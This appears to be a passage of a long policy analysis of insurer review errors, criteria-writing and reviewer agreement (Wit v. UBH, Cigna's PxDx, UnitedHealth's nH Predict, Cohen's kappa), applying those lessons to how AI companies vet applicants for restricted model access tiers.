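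CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that improper payments are those that don't meet program requirements, including underpayments and payments for which reviewers lacked enough information, so their total is not a measure of fraud. A doctor who gave necessary care but kept poor notes can add to it. Missing documents therefore inflate estimates of wrong approvals, just as they inflate estimates of wrong denials.

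Original Medicare doesn't require advance approval for skilled nursing care. Its improper payment rate for skilled nursing facilities was 11.8% in the 2025 report, down from 17.2% a year earlier (Ciolek 2026, *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*). AHIP therefore has a reasonable case that some nursing facility requests deserve scrutiny, but that doesn't justify a review process in which insurers reverse 95% of the denials that patients appeal.

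Medicare Advantage also has an improper payment rate, 6.09% in 2025, but it doesn't show how often insurers approved unnecessary scans. The Becker's article *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports that the errors came mainly from insurers that couldn't document their patients' diagnoses, which affect how much the government pays the insurers. The 2022 audit didn't measure unnecessary approvals either, because the auditors reviewed only denials.

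### Random re-review of AI access decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic could measure their own errors with the same method, by regularly giving random samples of refused and approved applications to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. The companies should mix the two groups and hide the original decisions so that reviewers don't lean toward confirming them. The auditors in 2022 knew that every case they reviewed was a denial.

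For each refusal, reviewers would need to determine whether the applicant met the published criteria and whether the applicant was legitimate. The 91-year-old's MRI shows why both matter. A testing firm with one uncertified partner could fail Anthropic's criteria and still do honest work, and reviewers who checked only the criteria would count the refusal as correct. Reviewers should also keep a separate record of applications that lacked a document, since applicants could fix those.

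Counting successful second applications would take much less work, but it would have all the problems of an overturn rate. Anthropic invites refused applicants to come back with stronger evidence, so a second-time approval might correct a mistake or reflect a new certificate. The count would also miss applicants who gave up or moved to a competitor. Some users complain about blocked prompts, but Anthropic would likewise learn its classifier's false positive rate only if people checked a random sample of those prompts.

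Measuring wrong approvals is harder. The 2022 audit estimated an error rate of about 13% reasonably well from 247 cases, but dangerous impostors are presumably far rarer. If reviewers checked 250 approved users at random and found no impostors, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000. If the rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 250 would include an impostor only about 22% of the time. Companies would need larger samples, especially in the tiers that permit attack code, and would still have to investigate suspicious accounts individually.

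A second review of the application might also miss an impostor whose documents fooled the first reviewer. Medicare's reviewers can ask for the medical records behind a payment, and AI companies can similarly check the logs of what approved users did with the model. For example, Anthropic could take a sample of Red Team accounts, compare the systems users targeted with the permissions their organizations had obtained, and ask for proof of permission where it was missing.

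## Wit v. United Behavioral Health and who writes the criteria

Reviewing a sample of decisions again shows whether reviewers applied the rules correctly, but it helps less when the rules are at fault. Many of the wrong denials in the 2022 Medicare audit came from criteria that insurers had added. United Behavioral Health (UBH), the part of UnitedHealth that manages mental health benefits, has spent more than a decade in court over criteria it wrote itself. The trial made its internal emails public, so the case shows in unusual detail how an insurer writes its rules.

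### Three sources of criteria

An insurer can write its own criteria, as UBH did, or license a commercial set, of which InterQual and MCG are the best known. Hospitals buy these sets too, so both sides of a dispute may be using the same text. But a commercial publisher isn't necessarily independent of insurers. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes UBH, bought InterQual's owner in 2022.

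The third option is to use criteria from a professional society. For addiction treatment, these are usually the ASAM Criteria, from the American Society of Addiction Medicine. LOCUS, from the American Association of Community Psychiatrists, serves the same purpose for adult mental health care.

### How a clinical judgment becomes a checklist

The disputed guidelines covered the "level of care", or how intensive a patient's treatment should be. The levels ranged from ordinary therapy sessions, through outpatient programs of about nine hours a week, to residential centers.

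A hypothetical patient has had severe depression for 12 years. She lives alone and has been hospitalized three times in two years, relapsing each time she went home. She is no worse this month than last. Her psychiatrist recommends a residential center.

Under LOCUS, a clinician rates the patient's risk of harm, ability to function, other illnesses, home environment, treatment history and engagement with treatment. A high rating on one can offset a low rating on another, so her history and home life could justify residential care even though she isn't in immediate danger. UBH's 2014 guidelines instead listed requirements joined by "AND". One was that nobody could treat her properly in a less intensive setting "due to acute changes" in her symptoms or circumstances. Neither has changed recently, so she doesn't qualify, however strong the evidence on every other point.

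The checklist is quicker to apply than LOCUS, and two reviewers using it would probably reach the same answer. But that answer would be about what had changed recently, and her psychiatrist wanted to know where she was most likely to recover.

### The patients and the trial

The Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019) describes ten patients. UBH stopped paying for Natasha Wit's residential treatment in 2013. Corinna Klein's psychiatrist prescribed two or three therapy sessions a week, but UBH would cover only one, explaining that more frequent sessions were typically for flare-ups or urgent situations. It never answered her psychiatrist's appeal. In four of the ten cases, UBH rejected an appeal the same day it refused the treatment. Its appeal reviewers had to use the same guidelines as the first reviewers, so an appeal couldn't correct a flaw in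 them.

After a ten-day trial without a jury, magistrate judge Joseph Spero ruled that the guidelines were much narrower than the standards that mental health professionals generally accept. He found that every version from 2011 to 2017 put too much weight on acute (recent and severe) symptoms and too little on the long-term illness behind them. The guidelines also pushed patients into less intensive care whenever that was safe, even if it was likely to work less well. In 2017 UBH removed the word "acute" from some passages, but Spero found that the requirements still meant the same.

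One UBH criterion required "clear and compelling evidence" that a patient needed continued treatment to avoid getting worse. UBH's outside expert, Thomas Simpatico, testified that this meant "reasonably likely", then conceded that the actual words set an "impossible metric". He argued that good practitioners would go straight to sources such as LOCUS, but UBH's reviewers had to follow the guidelines.

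Spero also found that financial incentives had "infected" the drafting. Staff from UBH's finance and "affordability" departments sat on the committee that approved the guidelines. UBH's addiction psychiatrists agreed that the company should switch to the ASAM Criteria, but the finance department wouldn't approve the change because it couldn't estimate the cost. In 2016 the approval committee voted to widen coverage of a therapy for autism. The chief executive overruled the committee and told staff to be "more mindful of the business implications".

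UBH had safeguards that might have caught these problems. It measured how consistently its reviewers applied the guidelines and met its 90% target every year from 2011 to 2016, but reviewers can apply a flawed guideline consistently. Two accrediting bodies approved UBH's guideline-writing process, but neither judged the content. UBH also paid outside clinicians $150 for written comments, asking whether the guidelines were easy to use and what to add or delete, but not specifically whether they matched accepted standards. An adviser representing child psychiatrists objected to the focus on recent changes anyway, but UBH kept the wording for 2016.

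### What the appeals changed

In 2020 Spero ordered UBH to reprocess about 67,000 denied claims and appointed a special master to supervise it from outside for ten years, according to Wagner Law Group (2024). The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, puts the number of patients at 50,000, half of them children.

Three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in a seven-page ruling in March 2022. By then UBH had completed the training Spero ordered and was still revising its criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Decision Requiring Reprocessing of 67,000 Behavioral Health Claims*. The judges replaced their ruling in January 2023 and again in August.

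The Ninth Circuit's August 2023 opinion in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* rejected part of Spero's reading of the insurance plans. Every plan covered only care consistent with accepted standards, but a plan could add other conditions, such as requiring the least costly alternative. The plans therefore didn't oblige UBH to pay for all care that met those standards, just as a minimum driving age doesn't entitle everyone above it to a license.

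The judges also rejected the order to reprocess every claim. The patients had chosen to challenge the guidelines as a whole, without proving that UBH owed any particular person benefits. But the guidelines included requirements that nobody disputed, such as that providers work within their training and license. Someone whom UBH had refused on that ground alone still belonged to the class, even though the flawed criteria had cost them nothing.

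Most of Spero's findings about the guidelines survived.

| Question | Trial court | Ninth Circuit, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Were the guidelines narrower than accepted standards? | Yes | Left the finding in place |
| Did UBH's financial interests influence them? | Yes | Left the finding in place |
| Did UBH break state laws that required outside criteria? | Yes, in four states | UBH didn't appeal this |
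| Did the plans oblige UBH to cover all care that met accepted standards? | Contradictory statements | No |
| Must UBH reprocess all the denied claims? | Yes | No |

In September 2024 the appeals court told Spero to enter judgment for UBH on some issues, because the appeals court's 2023 decision had already settled the claims for wrongly denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Behavioral Wins Another Round Over Mental Health Coverage* (2024). A year later Spero ruled that the patients could no longer argue that UBH had failed to follow the plans' terms, but could still argue that it had adopted the guidelines disloyally and carelessly, Wille reports in *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*.

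The Northern District of California's *Amended Remedies Order* (2026) replaced the 2020 order on February 3. UBH may not return to the old guidelines when it decides whether care meets accepted standards, and for five years any new criteria it adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards. The order does not appoint a special master or require UBH to reprocess claims, so after 12 years the patients had won better rules for future cases but no new decision on the treatment UBH had already refused.

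Another group of patients is suing over UBH's 2018 and 2019 guidelines. ArentFox Schiff reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case and found the complaint specific enough. The first group lost its remedy because its complaint lacked that specificity.

### The case for internal criteria

UBH pointed out that the plans gave it discretion to interpret their terms, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that this discretion included writing guidelines. The people in the case may have belonged to as many as 3,000 different plans, and a single set of guidelines made it more likely that patients with similar illnesses would get similar answers. Without one, each reviewer would have to decide what "generally accepted standards" meant, and Spero acknowledged that there was no single source for them. Written criteria also save time, since UBH's reviewers typically spent only about half an hour talking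 to the patient's doctor and writing up a decision, too little to work out the standards from scratch.

Outside criteria also involve conflicts of interest. One of the patients' two experts co-wrote the ASAM Criteria and was medical director of a network of addiction treatment centers. The other worked at a psychiatric center that offers residential treatment. People who provide treatment have a reason to define the need for it broadly. In a 2012 email, a UBH medical director warned that the ASAM Criteria usually led to more approvals because they were "more subjective and broader" than the company's own. Spero treated the email as evidence about cost, but a more subjective standard could also make decisions less consistent.

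UBH would have a better argument if its clinicians had made that objection. A senior medical director who took part in the discussions testified that he had never heard anyone raise a clinical objection to the ASAM Criteria. UBH did not adopt them because its finance department could not predict the cost.

### California's SB 855 and Medicare's rule

In 2020, California changed who writes the criteria. SB 855 requires insurers to judge mental health and addiction care by the current criteria of the nonprofit professional association for the relevant specialty. The Kennedy Forum, which sponsored the bill, points out that such state laws don't depend on how the Ninth Circuit interprets an insurance plan.

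California's law binds insurers but not employers that pay for their workers' care themselves and hire a company like UBH only to manage it. In Wit, 39,257 class members had plans of that kind and 27,734 had insured plans. If every state had had a law like California's, those laws would still not have covered about 59% of the class.

Regulators also have to check that insurers comply. Connecticut already required insurers to use the ASAM Criteria or show that their own criteria were consistent with it. UBH told the state's regulators in 2013 and 2015 that its guidelines covered three lower levels of residential addiction treatment. The guidelines did not cover them, and Spero found that UBH knew its statements were false.

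Medicare still lets Medicare Advantage insurers add their own criteria where its rules are general, but the 2023 rule requires them to show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care. They must publish the criteria along with their evidence and reasoning. For example, an insurer that required six weeks of therapy before a scan would have to justify a wait of that length.

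### Who should write the rules for AI access

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own tier rules, but unlike an insurer, which saves money by denying coverage, they earn money when approved customers use their models. A two-person testing firm may take as long to vet as a bank and will probably spend far less, so commercial pressure is more likely to produce rules that suit large customers than rules that are too strict for everyone.

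There is no public evidence that this has happened at either company. But outsiders learned what UBH's finance department had done only because federal law gave patients a right to loyal treatment and a way to sue. A penetration tester whom Anthropic turns down probably has no comparable right, so the companies would have to adopt safeguards voluntarily. They could keep sales and finance staff off the committees that draft the rules. They could also ask outside testers whether a specific requirement would exclude honest colleagues, since UBH's experience suggests that a general request for comments isn't enough.

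Following California's example would mean letting professional bodies write the criteria. An obvious candidate in security is CREST, whose accreditation Anthropic already accepts. But an organization that charges for accreditation gains customers when AI companies require it, much as treatment centers gain from broad criteria. Vetted access is also less than a year old, so there are no generally accepted standards to adopt. For now, Medicare's approach fits better. The company would write and publish the rules, and explain what each requirement achieves and whom it is likely to exclude.

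People can challenge criteria only if they can read them. UBH's denial letters usually named the guideline, so the patients' lawyers could compare its wording with the ASAM Criteria. Anthropic's published list of proofs allows the same kind of scrutiny. OpenAI's vaguer factors allow much less, and the unpublished federal framework allows almost none.

Even public rules can measure the wrong thing. UBH used recent change in a patient's condition, which is easy to check, as a proxy for the need for intensive treatment. People in crisis often do need such treatment, but so do many who are not in crisis. Anthropic uses certificates, registration dates and credits for finding flaws as proxies for honesty. Established firms collect these in the normal course of business, so rules based on them partly measure how closely an applicant resembles an established firm.

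Suppose that 90% of honest small firms and 50% of impostors meet each of the four requirements on Anthropic's list for small firms, and that meeting one requirement doesn't make meeting another more likely.

| Rule | Honest firms approved | Impostors approved |
|---|---|---|
| All four requirements | 66% | 6% |
| Any three of the four | 95% | 31% |

Allowing strengths to offset weaknesses, as LOCUS does, would spare most of the honest firms but let in five times as many impostors. Mental health professionals accept that kind of trade. Their standards call for the more intensive treatment when they are unsure, partly because no research shows that too much care leads to worse outcomes. An AI company can't assume that too much access is harmless.

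Gathering better evidence would help more than loosening the list of requirements. A reviewer could phone a client, at a number found independently, and ask whether it had hired the firm and permitted the test. If 90% of honest firms but only 5% of impostors could pass, the call would work better than all four requirements together. The reviewer would admit an uncertified tester with ten years of satisfied clients and reject a certified criminal with no clients. Some clients would refuse to confirm a confidential test, so the reviewer would still need another way to check those firms.

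## Medicare appeal judges and expert panels: how often reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can apply good criteria to the same file and still make different decisions. If this happens often, the outcome of a request depends partly on who reads it. Researchers have measured this disagreement among Medicare's appeal judges, among panels of doctors and, more recently, between doctors or nurses and AI systems.

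### The judges

If a Medicare contractor refuses to pay a claim, the provider or patient can ask it to reconsider, then appeal to an independent contractor, and then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the courts. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed at the Administrative Law Judge Level of Medicare Appeals* (2012) covers every appeal they decided in fiscal year 2010. The judges reversed the independent contractor's decision in the appellant's favor in 56% of appeals. Individual judges' reversal rates ranged from 18% to 85%.

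The judges heard different cases, and success rates varied between parts of Medicare, so differences in caseload probably explain some of this gap of 67 percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The auditors also interviewed judges, their staff and the contractors, and found that judges and contractors interpreted the same Medicare policies differently.

A provider who brings new records to a hearing must show good cause for not sending them earlier, but the regulations gave judges little guidance on what counts as good cause. One judge might admit late therapy notes and approve the claim, while another might exclude them and deny it. Staff also handled suspicions of fraud inconsistently. Judges ruled for the appellant less often when the Medicare agency took part. This may be because judges otherwise heard only one side, or because the agency joined cases it expected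 to win.

The inspector general recommended joint training for judges and contractors, clearer policies and a quality check on judges' decisions. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patient advocacy group, objected that the auditors had treated the high reversal rate as a sign of poor judging and had overlooked how rarely patients, as opposed to providers, won. Its executive director, Judith Stein, told American Medical News (2012) that judges would feel pressure to deny coverage. She said the real question was why contractors refused so many claims. The judges' reversal rate, like an insurer's overturn rate, doesn't show who was wrong, but neither objection explains why the judges differed so much from one another.

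### Cohen's kappa

A better test gives the same files to different reviewers. The simplest measure is the share of files on which they agree, but it can make them look better than they are. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of requests at random would still agree on 82% of them: 81% that both approve (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% that both refuse (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

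κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. By one common convention, a value below 0.4 is poor and one between 0.4 and 0.75 is fair to good.

Suppose two reviewers decide the same 100 requests.

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A approves** | 84 | 6 |
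| **Reviewer A refuses** | 6 | 4 |

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of the same 100 access requests and agree on 88. Kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Reviewer B approves six of the ten applicants reviewer A refuses. If each reviewer had approved half the requests and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

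### Three panels, the same scenarios

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a method for judging whether a procedure suits a particular kind of patient. Researchers using it write a long list of patient scenarios, with details such as symptoms, test results and earlier treatments. Nine experts separately rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the risks far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the risks), then meet to discuss their differences and rate it again.

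The method classes a procedure as appropriate for a scenario if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between. It also classes the procedure as uncertain, whatever the median, if at least three experts rate the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether nine other experts would have reached the same result. They studied hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus, and coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure they drew three panels at random from specialists whom medical societies had nominated, and the panels independently rated the same scenarios.

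| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heart procedure inappropriate? | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Is the heart procedure necessary? | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed far more often than the hysterectomy panels about inappropriate procedures, yet the kappas are almost identical. Judging from the figures, chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement for hysterectomy and about 90% for the heart procedure, because the panels put nearly all of the heart scenarios in the same category. The heart panels also agreed much better about who needed the procedure than about who shouldn't have it.

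Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to the records of patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so one panel would have found about twice as much inappropriate surgery as another. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. The researchers concluded that the ratings might be useful for comparing groups of patients, but that doctors and insurers shouldn't rely on them alone to decide an individual's care.

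How often panels agree on scenarios can also be a poor guide to how often they agree on patients, because many scenarios rarely occur. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but 1,020 actual operations fell into only 259 of them.

In *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012), Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues including Shekelle reviewed the research on the method and reached the conclusion in their title. The two conclusions are compatible, since a method can be accurate enough to estimate how much needless surgery a region performs but too rough to decide one patient's case. Neither the agreement nor the kappas show that the panels were right, because specialists with similar training can make the same mistake.

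### Reviewers and AI systems on identical files

Reviewers can agree much more closely when the rules are explicit and the file is simple. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, wrote 222 short invented cases based on South Korea's national rules on paying for cancer drugs. Three cancer specialists checked the answers, and then a nurse who reviews insurance requests independently assessed every case. The nurse agreed with the specialists on 211 cases, for a kappa of 0.93. Reviewers probably couldn't do much better than that on real files, which can run to hundreds of faxed or scanned pages.

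In each case, the patient met every condition, clearly failed at least one, or could not be judged because the file lacked a necessary fact. Seo and colleagues gave the cases and the official rules to six AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models recognized 93% to 99% of the eligible patients and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of the cases that were impossible to judge. When they missed one of these, they usually called the patient eligible. For instance, one cancer drug was covered for recurrent disease only as a second-line treatment, and a model might approve it when the file didn't show whether the patient had been treated before. Filling in missing information in this way accounted for 83% of all the models' errors.

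*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares an AI system with registered nurses, who do this job now. The system, from a company that sells automated review, read 7,166 real requests and recommended either approving each one or passing it to a person. Nurses reviewed the same files and disagreed with the system in about 6% of cases. Selvaraj and colleagues counted every disagreement as the system's error, although they acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be variable or biased. Without a second nurse's review of each file, nobody can tell whether two nurses would disagree more or less often than that.

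Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026) that an AI system that learns from past decisions could "replicate a bad human system."

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares a model's agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with each other, which Anterior's study does not do, though it covers grading answers to clinical cases and not insurance decisions. On one set of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On another set, the model agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. A company that tested the model only on the first set would have concluded that it was as reliable as a doctor.

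### Reducing disagreement, and the cost

Specific criteria probably do the most to help reviewers agree. The Korean reviewers' kappa of 0.93 is far above the panels' values of about 0.5 for inappropriate procedures, although the tasks were very different. But specific criteria can exclude people who should qualify. The Korean specialists noticed that the insurer pays for some drug combinations that don't strictly meet the written rules. The researchers' answer key followed the written rules, so a reviewer who scored perfectly would refuse patients whose treatment the insurer covers.

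The RAND method has experts rate cases separately on a fixed scale before they discuss them, so that a confident colleague can't sway the first ratings. Another remedy is to assign cases to specialists. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended finding out whether judges would be more consistent if they specialized. Reviewers who share a specialty may overlook the same things, so the RAND panels mix disciplines.

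In the 1990s, California's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, used a physician consultant to settle disputes. It almost always followed the consultant's recommendation, according to California Health Care Foundation's *Decreasing Variation in Medical Necessity Decision Making* (1999), so one doctor effectively decided the case. *Independent Medical Review Experiences in California, Phase I* explains that a 1998 state law gave patients a review by three medical experts when their plans refused certain treatments. Under the California insurance statute that FindLaw reprints, the majority prevails, and an even split favors treatment.

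If each of three reviewers is correct 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be correct about 90% of the time. But the extra reviewers add cost without improving accuracy if all three apply the same faulty criterion, as United Behavioral Health's reviewers did.

AI reviewers can also be consistent without being right. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) had AI agents handle simulated insurance cases from intake to decision, three times each. The agent that did best on the insurer's side, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 40% of those tasks correctly on all three attempts and 44% on at least one, so it failed 56% every time. A failure could mean a faulty letter or record rather than a wrong decision, but an insurer that measured only the agent's consistency would have rated it highly.

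### Two blind reviewers for AI access applications

The random samples proposed earlier for finding errors would also measure consistency if OpenAI and Anthropic sent each sampled application to two reviewers who couldn't see each other's decisions. The reviewers also shouldn't see any recommendation made by software. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress from its advisory commission on Medicaid, warns that a tool can present requests in a way that biases people toward agreeing with it.

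The companies could copy the design of a quality check on doctors' reports about disability pension claimants. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, every reviewer assessed the same 20 reports, and pairs of reviewers assessed another 240. The shared reports show whether one reviewer is unusually strict, and the pairs cover a wider range of cases. The companies could also test reviewers with invented applications. *Health Plans' Coverage Determinations for Technology-based Interventions* (2004) similarly surveyed insurers' medical directors with sample cases to see whether they followed their own plans' criteria.

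For each tier, the companies should publish how many applications both reviewers approved, how many both refused and how many they disagreed on. An agreement rate alone could hide disagreement over refusals. If Anthropic approved nearly everyone who applied for Defense Access, its reviewers could agree on 95% of applications and still disagree on most of those that at least one of them wanted to refuse. Separate figures for small firms and individuals would show whether reviewers find them harder to judge, provided each group had enough applications. Anterior's system had similar error rates for men and women, but the company couldn't draw a conclusion about race because only 920 files recorded it.

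Applications that split the reviewers should be a separate category. California's rule that a tie favors treatment suits a patient, but it would be reckless for a tier that allows attack code. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of honest applicants and 20% of impostors, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose the phone call to a past client described earlier clears 90% of honest applicants and 5% of impostors.

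| What happens to a split application | Honest applicants approved | Impostors approved |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves it | 99% | 36% |
| The company refuses it | 81% | 4% |
| The company phones a client and then decides | 97% | 6% |

The company would have to make the call for only 18% of honest applicants. In practice, the reviewers' mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a forgery good enough to fool one would often fool the other. Both would then approve the impostor, and because they agreed, the company wouldn't make the call.

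When reviewers disagree, the company's next step should depend on the reason. If the file lacks a fact, as in the Korean cases that were impossible to judge, the company can ask the applicant for it. If the reviewers read a requirement differently, the company should rewrite it. Anthropic's list for small firms, for example, asks for public information about testing services, and one reviewer might accept a single web page that another would reject. California's workers' compensation rules, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, require the review organization to disclose each reviewer's decision. An AI company could tell refused applicants that its reviewers had disagreed. This would help applicants decide whether to reapply, and it would not reveal to an impostor which check had failed.

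## Cigna, UnitedHealth and Medicare's WISeR pilot: automated review

A second reviewer is a useful check only if that reviewer reads the file. Some insurers use software to pick out claims to refuse. State laws and insurance policies often require a doctor to make the decision, but the company doctor who signs the refusals may spend only about a second on each.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary." ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the Cigna doctor who signed the refusal had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

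Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." The company kept a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one. Software compared the procedure and diagnosis on each bill with the list and marked the claim for denial if the pair wasn't there. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's records. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

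Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a file, they would have needed 50,000 hours.

Alan Muney, who led the team behind PxDx, said Cigna used to pay many small bills because reviewing them cost more than paying them. A denial that passed through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the test itself. PxDx made denials almost free. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would have kept about 95% of the savings even if it had lost every appeal.

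Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that the review doesn't keep anyone from getting care, since it happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Part of this defense is reasonable. Refusing to pay a $350 bill does less harm than refusing to allow treatment, and a list of matching codes is a sensible way to pay ordinary claims quickly. But a mismatch is a better reason to open the file than to deny the claim. ProPublica couldn't find out how many claims the system approved, and nobody has published a re-review of a random sample of the denials, so the error rate is unknown.

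Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then sought an external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They pointed out that Cigna had promised in its policies to have a medical director decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx.

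Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of its policies, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," conflicted with their plain language. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the patients had described PxDx accurately, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

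Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the policy terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their claims. The others could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in patients' interests, and Courthouse News reports that some could also sue under California's unfair competition law.

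In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm." Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company has also said only a small subset of services goes through the system.

By August 2026 two named patients remained in the lawsuit. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The patients planned to ask the court on October 29 to let them represent everyone affected, and trial was scheduled for November 2027. Another group is suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

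### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Cigna's software checked codes, while the software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, estimates how much follow-up care patients will need after leaving the hospital, such as the number of days in a nursing facility. It does this by comparing each patient with similar past patients. UnitedHealth uses it through its subsidiary naviHealth.

In November 2023, Medicare Advantage patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's estimates. They also allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the tool was inaccurate. Like other overturn rates, that figure is weak evidence about the denials nobody appealed.

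UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) that the allegations were "unfounded" and that medical directors make its decisions. A company statement in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and facilities what care a patient may need.

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the patients' seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith because a court can settle those by reading UnitedHealth's policy documents, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make coverage decisions. The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and the patients don't have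 to prove that Medicare's rules entitled them to the care.

Patients must normally finish four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of these patients had. Tunheim waived the requirement because the patients alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last level. If so, nobody could have finished the process.

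In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on why it developed nH Predict, how much money it expected to save, and how it evaluated the staff who recommended care. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) exempts the tool's source code, data and rules. The patients may therefore learn whether UnitedHealth pressed its staff to follow the forecasts without being able to test the forecasts' accuracy.

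The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced both together, the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. In August 2026 the patients and the company were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). No court has yet decided how the company used the tool.

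### Why an average makes a bad limit

A forecast can be accurate on average and still be a poor rule for one patient. Suppose that ten similar patients need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30 and 40 days in a nursing facility. Their average is 17 days, so a tool that predicts 17 for each of them is right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, seven patients have already gone home, but the other three lose care they need, and the sickest loses 23 days. Patients who recover quickly can't transfer their unused days to those three.

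Long stays often involve complications, such as an infection or a second fall, that the tool couldn't have accounted for on the first day. An insurer could reasonably use the forecast as a reminder to reassess the patient around day 17, but harm comes from using it as a limit.

A limit can also distort the data behind later forecasts. In this example, the insurer's records would show the three longest stays ending on day 17, and the average recorded stay would fall to about 13 days. If the insurer updated the tool with those records, the tool would predict shorter stays for the next group even though the patients were just as ill.

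### WISeR: prior authorization in traditional Medicare

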